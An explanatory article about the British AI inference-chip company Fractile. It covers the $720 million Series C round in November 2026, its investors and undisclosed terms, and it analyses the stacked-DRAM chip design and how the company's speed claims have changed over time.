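# Fractile's funding round of more than £500 million in November 2026

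## Fractile and how a venture funding round works

On 11 November 2026 Fractile, a British company that designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI), announced that it had raised $720 million, or about £540 million, by selling new shares. Four American venture capital firms led the round: Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint. More than a dozen other investors joined them, including two that belong to the British state, the Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank.

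Fractile told Reuters how much it had raised and who the four lead investors were. The Reuters article, *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round* (Tabahriti, 2026), attributes the $7 billion valuation to a person involved in the deal. Sovereign AI is the UK government's venture fund for British AI companies. The British Business Bank, the UK's state-owned development bank, invests both in funds and directly in growing companies.

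### The company and its founders

Fractile has offices in London and Bristol and plans to expand in Bristol, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The company has nothing on sale yet and expects to launch its first commercial chip in 2027. *Walter Goodwin biography*, an older page on the website of Inovia, one of Fractile's early investors, gives the launch date as 2026.

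Fractile's chips are for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it does its job well. After that the numbers normally stay fixed, and the model uses them to calculate a response to each question a user types. A language model typically builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the hardware has to move a great deal of data between processor and memory. Hard problems can take tens of millions of tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026), so small delays add up to long waits. Fractile's idea is to bring memory and processor much closer together.

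Chip companies have a commercial reason to pick inference over training, because a developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference as long as people use the model. According to The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026), Fractile and several other young chip companies are betting that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is strongest in training, while inference accounts for most of the spending once a model is in use and leaves more room for specialised designs.

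Most accounts name Walter Goodwin as Fractile's only founder, but Yuhang Song also has a good claim to be one. Goodwin started the company in 2022 as a doctoral student at Oxford's Robotics Institute, according to Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026), and is still its chief executive. Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Chip maker Fractile in talks to raise $200m at unicorn valuation*, names the founders as Goodwin and Song, another Oxford doctoral student, who served as chief technology officer until May 2024. Song's own account, in The Star's *Oxford AI star Song Yuhang returns to China* (2026), describes Song as "the leading founder at the time". Fractile's website does not mention Song.

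Song and Inovia's biography of Goodwin also date the founding to 2021. The dates would be consistent if Song and Goodwin began a project in 2021 and set up a company in 2022, but that is a guess.

Song's departure is somewhat relevant to the funding. In February 2026 Sifted, which covers European startups, reported that Song had left after concerns arose over links to China, citing three people familiar with the matter. Two of them pointed to Song's earlier attendance at a Chinese university with military ties, Beihang University in Beijing, which is on a US export-control list but is not under British sanctions. Fractile says Song left "to pursue other technical and business interests". Without using the word "founder", its spokesperson added that it is common for "people involved in early research and exploration" to move on. No one has suggested that Song did anything wrong or passed on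 any intellectual property.

City AM's *China ties force co-founder exit at UK AI startup Fractile* quotes Suki Fuller, who advises startups, as saying that American funding is "effectively off the table" for a company with a co-founder or senior executive from one of these universities. This is one adviser's opinion, and nobody has shown that it explains this case. American firms have, however, led both large rounds Fractile has raised since.

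### How a round works

A chip designer spends heavily for years before it has anything to sell, and banks seldom lend to a company in that position. So it sells pieces of itself. In a venture round the company creates new shares and sells them to investors, normally at one negotiated price. The cash goes to the company, and the existing shareholders keep the shares they had. (Founders and employees sometimes sell a few of their own shares at the same time. Those sales bring the company nothing.)

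Companies usually raise venture funding in stages. A seed round pays for the first work on an idea, and Series A, Series B and Series C follow. The letters show the order of the rounds, not their size. Each round is meant to fund the company until it has the next piece of evidence, such as a working prototype or a signed customer. Good evidence lets the company sell shares at a higher price in the next round. Investors like the arrangement because they can stop investing if the evidence is bad.

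One investor or a small group leads a funding round. The lead examines the business, negotiates the price and terms, and usually invests one of the largest sums. The terms include seats on the board, the right to block certain decisions, and who gets money back first if the company is later sold at a low price. Other investors then join, mostly on the terms the lead has agreed. A long list of investors in an announcement is therefore weaker evidence about the price than it looks, because many of them accepted a price someone else negotiated. Neither of the British state's two investors led the November round.

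Suppose a company has 8 million shares, half held by its founder and half by early backers, and wants to raise $20 million. The founder and the lead investor agree that the company is worth $80 million before the new money arrives. This is the pre-money valuation. Dividing it by the 8 million existing shares gives a price of $10 a share, so $20 million buys 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares at $10 each, giving it a post-money valuation of $100 million, which equals the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

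| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 4 million | 50% | 4 million | 40% |
| Early backers | 4 million | 50% | 4 million | 40% |
| Lead investor, paying $15 million | none | 0% | 1.5 million | 15% |
| Other new investors, paying $5 million | none | 0% | 0.5 million | 5% |

The founder still has 4 million shares, but they now make up 40% of the company, down from half. When a company issues new shares, existing stakes shrink, which is called dilution. The founder's stake is worth the same on paper right after the round, because half of an $80 million company and 40% of a $100 million company are both worth $40 million. But the founder gives up some voting power and a share of the company's future value. Early backers often have the right to keep their percentage by buying enough of the new shares at the new price.

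A new investor's stake is the sum it paid divided by the post-money valuation. Someone who put $1 million into the invented company would own 1% of it. Dividing by the pre-money valuation is an easy mistake, and it would put the new investors' combined stake at 25% when it is 20%. Readers can make the same mistake when a news story doesn't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. If a company raises $20 million "at a valuation of $100 million", the new investors own 20% if that figure is post-money and a little under 17% if it is pre-money.

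### The money Fractile raised before November 2026

Fractile worked out of public view for its first two years. In July 2024 it announced a $15 million seed round (Kahn, 2024, *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*). Three investors led the round: Kindred Capital, a London venture firm; the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund financed by a group of NATO governments; and Oxford Science Enterprises, which backs companies that started at the University of Oxford. Individual investors included Hermann Hauser, who co-founded the computer maker Acorn, and Amar Shah, who co-founded the self-driving company Wayve. Tech.eu's *Fractile secures $15M funding for better hardware for AI inference* (2024) put the total raised to that date at $17.5 million, so about $2.5 million must have come in earlier.

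That autumn, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, awarded Fractile £5 million under a programme to cut the cost of AI hardware. Fractile was one of 12 recipients sharing almost £50 million, according to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024). The award was research funding rather than part of a venture round, but it means the state was paying for Fractile's work two years before Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank bought shares.

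In January 2025 Pat Gelsinger, who had recently left as CEO of the chipmaker Intel, announced that he had personally invested in Fractile. CTech's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger reinvents himself as an angel investor* counts his investment as part of the seed round.

Sifted reported in February 2026 that Fractile had secured a further $22.5 million, and Dharampal-Hornby attributes the money to the same three investors that had led the seed round. Neither Sifted nor Dharampal-Hornby labels the round, but it was probably the Series A, since Fractile's next round was a Series B. The price of those shares is not public either.

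Also in February 2026, Fractile promised to spend £100 million over three years on its operations in London and Bristol, including a new hardware engineering site in Bristol. At The Next Web's exchange rate, that was $132 million, more than three times the venture money Fractile was then known to have raised. Sifted asked the company how it would find the money and got no answer.

On 31 March the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Fractile was seeking $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion and that the venture firm Accel and Oxford Science Enterprises were involved in the talks. On 13 May the company announced a Series B of $220 million. The Next Web understood that Accel had led it. SiliconANGLE names three co-leads, Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund, and Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised them, confirms all three in *Latham Advises Lead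 Investors on Fractile’s US$220 Million Funding Round* (2026). Conviction, Gigascale, O1A, Felicis, Buckley Ventures and 8VC also took part, along with existing backers.

The Next Web described the $220 million as enough to take the chip through tape-out (the point at which a designer sends the finished plans to a factory), build its software and begin work with early customers. It was not meant to pay for volume production, so on that account Fractile was always going to need more money.

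The Series B valued Fractile at around $1 billion, a figure that Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, takes from Bloomberg. Whether this was a pre-money or a post-money valuation remains unsettled. Dina calls a later valuation pre-money and explains the term, but leaves the May figure bare, and so does Stanciuc (2026), in *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*. The two readings work out as follows:

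| If the $1 billion was | Value before the new money | Value after it | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money | $1 billion | $1.22 billion | 18% |
| Post-money | $780 million | $1 billion | 22% |

For people who already held shares, the difference is modest. Someone who owned 10% of Fractile before May and bought nothing in the round would have owned 8.2% afterwards on the first reading and 7.8% on the second. The difference matters more for estimating how much the share price has risen since. The usual method is to divide the next round's pre-money valuation by the last round's post-money valuation, which here could be $1 billion or $1.22 billion.

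The reported sums add up to about $260 million of venture funding before November 2026. The $22.5 million may have been an advance on the Series B, in which case the total is roughly $237 million. The Series C, six months after the Series B, raised about three times as much as all the earlier venture funding combined.

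## How much was raised and who invested

The government and Fractile both announced the Series C on 11 November. The Cabinet Office put the total at "over £500 million". Fractile gave Reuters a figure of $720 million, which Walter Goodwin also gave in a LinkedIn post reported in EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026).

The two figures, $720 million and more than £500 million, agree. Reuters printed an exchange rate of $1 to £0.7492 under Tabahriti's article, and at that rate $720 million is about £539 million. It would fall short of £500 million only if a dollar were worth less than 69.4p.

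This is a weak check, though, because "over £500 million" fits any total above about $667 million. The government gave no exact figure in pounds, so the $720 million figure relies on Fractile's own statement. Earlier reports make it believable. An August report put the planned raise at $600 million, and Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, citing the Telegraph, put it at around $700 million shortly before the announcement.

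The British state's two investors took part in the round itself, so whatever they paid is inside the $720 million and doesn't come on top of it. (Confusingly, Sovereign AI also started with £500 million. That sum is for all its investments together.)

### Who led and who joined

HedgeCo.Net's *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), which cites the company and its investors, also mentions Fractile's four lead investors, Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint.

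The Cabinet Office named only three private investors, CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, and did not say who led the round. It omitted two of the leads, Thrive and Founders Fund, and listed CapitalG first, although that fund, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, participated without leading. The Cabinet Office wrote "investors including", so the omissions do not make its list wrong.

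Tech.eu's headline, *Lightspeed and Alphabet's CapitalG back Fractile in £500M plus funding round* (2026), could give readers the same impression. Tech.eu published the article a little over an hour after the government's announcement and used the same rounded figures in pounds, so it probably relied on that announcement.

Founders Fund is the only investor that led both of Fractile's 2026 rounds. The other three investors that led the November round were not among those named in May.

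Three of the four investors that led Fractile's round appear to have been new to the company, which is somewhat reassuring about the price. Existing shareholders gain on paper when a new round sets a higher price, so if they alone lead a round, its price is weaker evidence of the company's value than one that newcomers negotiated. The four have not said which of them negotiated Fractile's price.

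The fullest list of investors comes from Fractile, and Evertiq reproduces it. It has 19 names and ends with unnamed "existing backers". Tabahriti and Stanciuc give shorter versions, which both leave out Felicis and Gigascale Capital, among others. Evertiq's *Fractile raises $220M to build next generation of inference hardware* (2026) lists these two as investors in the May round, although Fractile names them separately from its "existing backers", as if they were new.

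Fractile's list does not include Georgian, a Canadian firm that also took part. HedgeCo.Net, citing Georgian, reports that Accel and Conviction, which are also not on the list, invested again. Both had bought shares in May, so they would count as "existing backers".

Dragoneer, the third name, probably invested, but it is the least certain name in the table. HedgeCo.Net credits the list that includes Dragoneer to Reuters and "investor disclosures". The Reuters article doesn't mention Dragoneer, but an investor's own disclosure is decent evidence. Dragoneer is unlikely to be one of the existing backers, because it isn't on any published list for Fractile's earlier rounds.

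"New" in the table means that the investor is not on any published list of investors in an earlier round. Some of those lists were incomplete, so one or two of the "new" investors may already have owned shares.

| Investor | Kind | Home | New or returning | Who names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Capital (lead) | Venture firm | US | New | Fractile |
| Founders Fund (lead) | Venture firm | US | Returning | Fractile |
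| Lightspeed (lead) | Venture firm | US | New | Fractile, government |
| Redpoint (lead) | Venture firm | US | New | Fractile, government |
| Bain Capital Ventures | Venture firm | US | New | Fractile |
| SV Angel | Venture firm | US | New | Fractile |
| Felicis | Venture firm | US | Returning | Fractile, Georgian |
| Gigascale Capital | Venture firm | US | Returning | Fractile |
| Accel | Venture firm | US | Returning | Georgian |
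| Conviction | Venture firm | US | Returning | Georgian |
| Balderton | Venture firm | UK | New | Fractile, Balderton |
| 20VC | Venture firm | UK | New | Fractile |
| DST Global | Growth investor | Offices in several countries | New | Fractile |
| Georgian | Growth investor | Canada | New | Fractile, Georgian |
| Dragoneer | Growth investor | US | New | Investor disclosures, according to HedgeCo.Net |
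| CapitalG | Corporate fund (Alphabet) | US | New | Fractile, government |
| Shopify Ventures | Corporate fund (Shopify) | Canada | New | Fractile |
| BlackRock | Asset manager | US | New | Fractile |
| T. Rowe Price | Asset manager | US | New | Fractile |
| Elad Gil | Individual | US | New | Fractile |
| Sovereign AI | Public body | UK | New | Fractile, government |
| British Business Bank | Public body | UK | New | Fractile, government |

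Fifteen of the 22 investors are American and four are British, including two owned by the British state. Most of the money probably also came from American investors, because all four lead investors are American and leads usually contribute the most.

Several earlier backers are missing from the table, including Factorial Funds, which co-led the May round, and Kindred Capital, the NATO Innovation Fund and Oxford Science Enterprises, which led the seed round. Any of them may have bought more shares as an unnamed "existing backer". The round diluted the stakes of any that didn't.

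### What the investors want

A venture firm invests other people's money, much of it from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and has to return it with a profit, usually after about ten years. Most of the startups it backs will return little or nothing, so it needs a few that grow enormously. It gets cash only when it can sell its shares, normally because the startup has listed on a stock exchange or a larger company has bought it. Growth investors do much the same thing later in a company's life, investing larger sums. They expect fewer failures and accept smaller multiples of their money in exchange.

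Balderton gave technical reasons for investing. According to Evertiq, Phil Chambers, a partner at the firm, pointed to Fractile's stacking of memory directly on top of the processor. He also liked that Fractile does everything itself, from the silicon to the software and the machine learning research, and said the resulting design "delivers both speed and scale". His comments are good evidence of which argument won investors over, but Balderton had just bought shares, so they are poor evidence that the chip works. Stanciuc points out that Fractile has yet to demonstrate the gains in a production chip.

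Asset managers such as BlackRock and T. Rowe Price mostly buy shares in listed companies on behalf of savers and institutions. T. Rowe has explained why it also buys shares in private companies, though not with reference to Fractile. When it closed an $880 million fund for such investments in December, it said that "companies are remaining private longer" and often get very large before they list. An investor that waits for the listing misses that growth. HedgeCo.Net's *T. Rowe Price Closes Its First Dedicated Late-Stage Private Fund Above Target* (2026) reports that T. Rowe has invested $28.2 billion in 321 private companies since 2007, and that 189 of those investments have ended in a listing, a sale or some other exit.

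T. Rowe also argues that late-stage investing is attractive because a company's performance, competitive position and options for eventually selling the shares are more developed by then. Fractile's round is large enough to count as late-stage, but the company has no product on sale and so no commercial performance to examine. T. Rowe may have made an exception or bought the shares through a fund with different investment criteria.

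Anthropic, the American AI developer, is one of the largest holdings in the new T. Rowe fund. Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is interested in becoming an early customer for Fractile's chips. If it becomes one, T. Rowe will own part of both Fractile and one of its customers.

The arrival of asset managers in rounds like this one has a drawback, according to HedgeCo.Net. When companies raise such sums before they have revenue, investors in venture funds end up with more of their money in a few risky hardware companies.

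Corporate funds invest a parent company's money to make a profit, but the parent may also want an early look at a technology it could buy or might have to compete with. Both are possible for CapitalG's parent, Alphabet, since Google designs its own AI chips and runs some of the world's most heavily used AI models. CapitalG's investment doesn't mean Google has ordered Fractile's chips. Shopify, which makes software for online shops and doesn't sell chips, would be interested in Fractile mainly as a user of AI.

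Elad Gil, the only individual in the table, is a former Twitter executive who has backed many technology startups. Companies often want investors like him for their advice and contacts as much as their money.

The public investors also aim to support the British economy. The British Business Bank exists to help companies get the finance to "start up, scale up and stay in the UK", as the Cabinet Office puts it, and ministers linked the Fractile investment to jobs, industry and less reliance on foreign technology. The people who manage the money talked more about Fractile's technology, as Balderton did. Joséphine Kant, an investment partner at Sovereign AI, praised the company's expertise in chips, software and machine learning and said its approach could "compete with the very best globally". Leandros Kalisperas, the British Business Bank's chief investment officer, talked about faster chips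 with greater capacity and lower costs.

The two aims are usually compatible, because if Fractile fails it will neither make a profit nor employ anyone in Bristol. They would conflict if a foreign chipmaker offered a high price for the company. An ordinary venture firm would be glad to sell, but a public investor that wanted Fractile to stay British would have to decide how much profit to give up.

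### The terms nobody has published

Fractile and its investors have not disclosed how much each investor put in. EconoTimes notes that the government did not say how much either public body invested. An equal split of $720 million among the 19 investors Fractile named would be about $38 million each, but the actual amounts surely varied.

Board seats are also undisclosed, so it is unclear which of the four leads now have one and whether Goodwin and the early backers still hold a majority. A lead investor often gets a seat, and with it a vote on decisions such as who runs the company and whether to sell it.

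The terms of the shares are also not public. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them the right to get their money back before holders of ordinary shares receive anything. Suppose a buyer later pays only $30 million for the invented company from earlier, which sold a fifth of itself for $20 million. If all the shares are equal, the new investors get $6 million and everyone else gets $24 million. If the new investors have the right to be repaid first, they get $20 million and everyone else gets $10 million. The right makes no difference when a company does very well, because investors then do better by taking their percentage. But it protects them when the company does badly, so they can agree to a higher price for the shares.

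It is also unclear whether existing shareholders sold any of their shares as part of the deal. Fractile says it "raised" $720 million, which would normally mean that the company received all of it. But companies sometimes include shareholders' sales in the total they announce. The money from those sales goes to the sellers, so if Fractile did this, it received less than $720 million.

### What the money is for

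Goodwin said the money would help Fractile ship its chips sooner, according to EconoTimes, but did not say when in 2027 the first ones would ship. HedgeCo.Net reports that the investors expect a "platform ramp" in the second half of that year. A ramp is the increase from the first few working units to volume production.

Fractile had given almost the same purpose for the May round, saying the money would speed up "getting our first chips and systems into customers' hands", Evertiq reported. So the stated purpose doesn't explain why Fractile needed another $720 million six months later.

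Volume production is the most likely explanation, because the May funding was not meant to cover it, according to The Next Web. A chip designer without its own factory has to reserve capacity at someone else's, often months ahead, and buy memory and other parts for complete systems. It may have to pay for much of this before its customers pay for anything. This is an inference from how the industry works, as Fractile has not published a budget.

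Fractile may also use some of the money for the £100 million of spending in Britain that it promised in February, which is less than a fifth of the round.

If the first chips come back from the factory with a serious fault, Fractile will have to correct the design and have them made again, which can easily take several months and would probably push the ramp into 2028. Fractile would still have to pay its engineers during the delay, with little or no revenue from chips, but a large cash reserve would let it survive.

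## What the chip is meant to do and what has been shown

Fractile wants its chip to run large language models much faster than graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells and most AI companies use. Nearly all of the promised gain comes from reading memory faster. The argument for focusing on memory is good and can be checked with simple arithmetic, but the evidence that Fractile has a chip that reads memory faster is much weaker.

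### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

A trained model contains numbers called weights, which the processor uses to calculate each token. There are far too many to keep on an ordinary processor, so they are stored in separate memory chips. The processor reads in some weights, uses them and discards them to make room for more, then starts again for the next token. Goodwin has said this could mean moving terabytes for every word, according to GIXtools' *Startup Fractile tackles AI inference bottlenecks with new chip design*, a repost of a Network World article that seems to date from 2025.

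Many large models get by with less, because they use only some of their weights for any one token. Engineers call these the active weights. For a single user, they set a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. For a model with 100 billion active weights of one byte each, the hardware must read 100 gigabytes to produce each token. At 8 terabytes a second, this takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit, but ten times the bandwidth would raise it to 800.

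A user asking for a recipe wouldn't care about the higher speed, since 80 tokens a second is already faster than anyone reads. But a 10-million-token job would take about 35 hours at the lower speed and three and a half hours at the higher one.

Operators can already get around the ceiling on GPUs. Splitting a model across eight chips, so that each reads an eighth of the weights, can make it up to eight times as fast, though the chips lose some time exchanging results. A small, fast model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single reading of its weights. A claim to be "ten times faster than a GPU" therefore means little without the number of GPUs and how they were set up.

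### Many users and long contexts

Companies that run models usually serve many people at the same time, so the processor can read a weight once and use it for everyone waiting for a token. Engineers call this batching.

Suppose the processor in the example can do 4,000 trillion operations a second. A token takes about 200 billion operations (a multiplication and an addition for each active weight), which is 0.05 milliseconds of work, compared with 12.5 milliseconds of reading. With one user, the processor is idle more than 99% of the time. Fractile made a similar complaint in its 2024 launch announcement, printed in Semiconductor Digest, saying that very expensive hardware often runs at "a small fraction of its theoretical capability". With 250 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so nothing is idle. Each user still gets 80 tokens a second, for a total of 20,000.

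With ten times the bandwidth, the same processor would be fully busy at 25 users, each getting 800 tokens a second. Answers would arrive ten times sooner, but the total output would still be 20,000 tokens a second. A drug company waiting for a long calculation would pay extra for that speed, while a company running a cheap chatbot for millions of people might not.

Long contexts make the case for bandwidth stronger. A model's context is the text it is working from: the user's question, any documents and everything the model has written so far. For each token of context the model stores some intermediate results, and it rereads them whenever it writes a new token. Unlike the weights, these belong to one user, so batching doesn't spread the cost of reading them. If they take up 100 kilobytes per token of context, which is a plausible size, the example works out like this:

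| Situation | Data read for each round of tokens | Speed per user at 8 TB a second | Speed per user at 80 TB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, short context | 100 GB | 80 tokens a second | 800 tokens a second |
| 20 users, short contexts | 100 GB | 80 | 800 |
| 1 user, context of 1 million tokens | 200 GB | 40 | 400 |
| 50 users, contexts of 100,000 tokens each | 600 GB | 13 | 133 |

In the last row, the processor is far below its arithmetic limit, so ten times the bandwidth gives ten times as many tokens in total, and each could cost much less. The memory must also be big enough to hold all 600 gigabytes.

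Fractile talks most about work with long contexts. w.media's *Fractile raises US$ 220 million for AI inference hardware* (2026) reports the company's argument that GPUs lack the bandwidth for this work. The argument holds up, but how much a customer would gain depends on their mix of work, and the gain could be small for short questions in large batches.

### Three places to put the memory

Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor. DRAM is the dense, comparatively cheap memory that holds most of a computer's working data. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* explains why stacking it helps. An ordinary memory module on a circuit board has 64 data wires and delivers about 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM4, the version standardised in 2025, has 2,048 wires and delivers up to 2 terabytes a second, 40 times as much. A circuit board can't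 carry that many wires to a chip, so manufacturers mount the stack and the processor less than a tenth of a millimetre apart on a slab of silicon with much finer wiring. Four such stacks would supply the 8 terabytes a second in the example.

The wires between an HBM stack and the processor have to cross the processor's edge, which has room for only a limited number of them. HBM is also expensive and in short supply.

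SRAM, a faster kind of memory, can sit on the processor itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It takes up more space than DRAM because it usually needs six transistors to store each bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. The first inference chip from Groq, an American company that uses SRAM this way, holds about 230 megabytes, so the 100 gigabytes of weights in the example would fill more than 400 chips. Cerebras, another American company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that holds 44 gigabytes, so the same weights would need three.

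Fractile now proposes to stack DRAM directly on top of the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. The two are joined face to face, so connections can run vertically across the whole surface instead of out through the sides. The shorter distances also reduce the energy needed to move each bit. The company says this gives "radically better bandwidth and speed than HBM", with enough capacity for the largest models at long context, Evertiq reports. It gave no figures for bandwidth or capacity, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations above for Fractile's chip.

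Fractile also calls its joint design of memory and logic "uniquely close". But d-Matrix, an American rival, has designed a second-generation chip that stacks DRAM beneath the logic for the same purpose, according to *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026). Fractile's version may be better, but stacking alone won't make it unique.

### How the design changed

Fractile began with a different chip. In 2024 it announced that the chip was to use "in-memory compute", doing the arithmetic inside the memory so that the weights never have to move. New circuits were to handle 99.99% of the operations this way. Andes Technology (2024), which licensed a processor design to Fractile, described the product in the same terms that October.

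The memory was SRAM, and Flaherty's *CEO interview* quotes Goodwin saying that "a good portion of the chip is SRAM cells". The interview is undated but must come from early 2025, since it mentions Pat Gelsinger's investment that January. Goodwin also said the plan had a weakness, because each square millimetre of silicon had become much more expensive while SRAM cells had nearly stopped shrinking. Fractile meant to save money by using a manufacturing process a step behind the newest.

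In February 2026, when Fractile promised to spend £100 million in Britain, Computing's *Fractile announces £100m expansion amid wider push for UK AI leadership* still described the goal as in-memory compute. On 13 May, the day of the Series B announcement, SiliconANGLE reported that Goodwin had told the Wall Street Journal the chip used neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM. He presumably meant that SRAM wouldn't hold the model, since practically every processor has a little of it. The Next Web reported the same day that the chip multiplies inside SRAM cells, probably based on older material. By November Fractile itself was describing stacked DRAM.

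Fractile almost certainly changed its design between early 2025 and May 2026, though it has not announced or explained a change. The most likely reason is that models and contexts kept growing while SRAM capacity did not. Some of the earlier work may survive in the new chip, because a designer could put in-memory circuits underneath a stack of DRAM, and much of the software should carry over.

A November article, *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch* (Hart, 2026), still describes the chips as embedding memory directly into the die, which is a single piece of silicon. That fits the old design better than the stack the company describes.

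The change weakens some of the evidence, because the simulations and test chips from 2024 and early 2025 tested an SRAM design and reveal little about whether DRAM bonded to logic will work. The manufacturing risk has also changed. In 2024 Fractile promoted its technology as suited to chip factories' standard, unmodified processes, but custom DRAM in a three-dimensional stack is much harder to manufacture.

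### Why stacking is hard

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, faster when the chip is warm, so the memory has to keep rewriting it. Ordinary DRAM has to refresh itself twice as often above 85°C, and its makers generally don't guarantee it beyond 95°C, so it is poorly suited to sitting on a processor running at full load. If the DRAM is on top of the logic, as Fractile's investor Balderton describes it, and the cooler is on top of both, the processor's heat has to escape through the memory. d-Matrix puts the DRAM underneath, so the processor can sit next to the cooler, but power and data then have to get past the memory to reach the processor.

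Fractile may intend to run the processor at lower power. Goodwin told Flaherty that the earlier design would produce little heat per square millimetre. But at lower power the processor would do less arithmetic per second, so it would fall behind a GPU at a smaller batch size.

Yield, the share of finished parts that work, is another problem. If a stack has five layers, each with a 95% chance of being good, only 77% of stacks will work even if the bonding never fails. Testing the layers before bonding them helps a lot, and HBM makers have learned to stack as many as 16 dies and sell the result in huge volumes, so money and practice can solve the problem. But HBM has an advantage, because manufacturers can test finished stacks and discard any faulty ones before attaching them to a processor. When the memory is bonded to the logic, a fault in one can ruin the other.

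Etched, an American rival that combines SRAM with HBM, makes the same criticisms. According to StorageReview, it says its design avoids the compromises on cost, yield, reliability and heat that come with stacked DRAM and with SRAM alone. These are the right concerns, though Etched has an interest in raising them.

Supply may be an equally serious problem. According to Stanciuc, one aim of the design is to avoid competing with much bigger customers for HBM, which is scarce. But Fractile still needs a manufacturer to make DRAM to its specification. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply, and a startup without a product is a small customer for any of them. Smaller specialists are appearing. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes a Taiwanese designer of custom DRAM that bonds directly to a processor. The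 company expects to ship stacked memory in 2027, the same year as Fractile, so the market for this sort of part is only beginning to form.

### A millionfold against fortyfold

Goodwin's case for the chip starts from how much faster chip performance has grown than memory bandwidth. In Stanciuc's version of the comparison, performance has grown about a millionfold over the past 25 years and memory bandwidth only about 40 times, a 25,000-fold gap. Goodwin told the Financial Times that today's leading models are "drinking through a straw".

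Memory bandwidth is growing more slowly than processor performance. Chen (2026) also reports this gap, and that it is holding AI chips back, in *Breaking AI's memory wall*, an article about a former vice-president of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The size of the gap seems to come from comparing the best modern processors with ordinary memory. The fortyfold figure is roughly right for the memory in a desktop computer, where a good module delivered about 2.1 gigabytes a second in 2001 and delivers about 51 now, a 24-fold increase. It can't be right for AI chips, because a single stack of HBM4 is already forty times as fast as one of today's ordinary modules. The millionfold figure only makes sense for AI chips. A desktop processor managed several billion operations a second in 2001, and it takes one of the latest AI chips, doing its least precise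 arithmetic, to beat that a million times over.

Nvidia's published specifications allow a fairer test. Its V100, from 2017, could do 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 0.9 terabytes a second. The B200, which it announced in 2024, manages about 2,250 trillion and 8 terabytes. Computing grew 18 times and bandwidth nine times, so the gap doubled in seven years. At that pace it would widen about twelvefold in 25 years. (Chips have gained more speed than this by switching to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but smaller numbers also take fewer bytes to read, so the switch relieves the memory about as much as the processor.)

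Twelvefold is a real problem for chip designers and a perfectly good reason to start a company. The 25,000-fold figure is best ignored.

### The claims about speed

Fractile's claims for its chip have shrunk over time. In 2024 the company told Kahn that, based on simulations, it believed it could run a large language model 100 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. The launch announcement called these figures "initial targets". A Converge Digest profile from the time of the May round gives up to 25 times faster at a tenth of the cost, and The Next Web found the same numbers in what it called "more recent investor materials". In November Goodwin claimed "up to 10 times faster".

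Another figure from May appears in Particle.news' *Fractile Raises $220 Million to Build Faster AI Inference Chips*, which reports that Fractile claimed a rise from about 40 tokens a second to about 1,200. That is a 30-fold increase, close to the 25-fold one in the investor materials, but the article is an automated summary of other outlets' reporting and so a weak source for a number.

| Date | Claimed speed | Claimed cost | Compared with | Source |
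|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100 times faster | 10 times cheaper | Nvidia's GPUs | Kahn |
| October 2024 | About 100 times faster | 10 times cheaper | "Existing hardware" | Andes Technology |
| 2025 | 100 times faster | 10 times cheaper | Nvidia's GPUs | GIXtools |
| May 2026 | Up to 25 times faster | A tenth of the cost | Current GPU systems | The Next Web |
| May 2026 | 1,200 tokens a second, up from 40 | No figure | Not stated | Particle.news |
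| November 2026 | Up to 25 times faster | A tenth of the cost | "Existing hardware" | Hart |
| November 2026 | Up to 10 times faster | No figure | Not stated | Stanciuc |

Hart's figures match those from May and probably repeat them. Goodwin's figure of "up to 10 times" is the better guide to what Fractile claims now.

Part of the fall from 100 to 10 is probably a real loss of speed, because SRAM is faster than DRAM and giving it up for capacity should make the chip somewhat slower. Another part may come from improvements in GPUs. The H100, the Nvidia chip that many data centres were using in 2024, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, and the B200 reads 8. A chip with 100 times the bandwidth of the H100 would have about 42 times that of the B200.

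These claims all omit the GPU model, the number of chips on each side, the language model used, the context length and the number of users sharing the machine. Depending on such details, the same two machines could differ by a factor of ten or hardly at all, as the worked example shows. GIXtools reports that in 2025 Goodwin linked the speed directly to "a hundred-fold increase in effective bandwidth", which suggests that the company was thinking of a single user or a small group, the case where bandwidth matters most.

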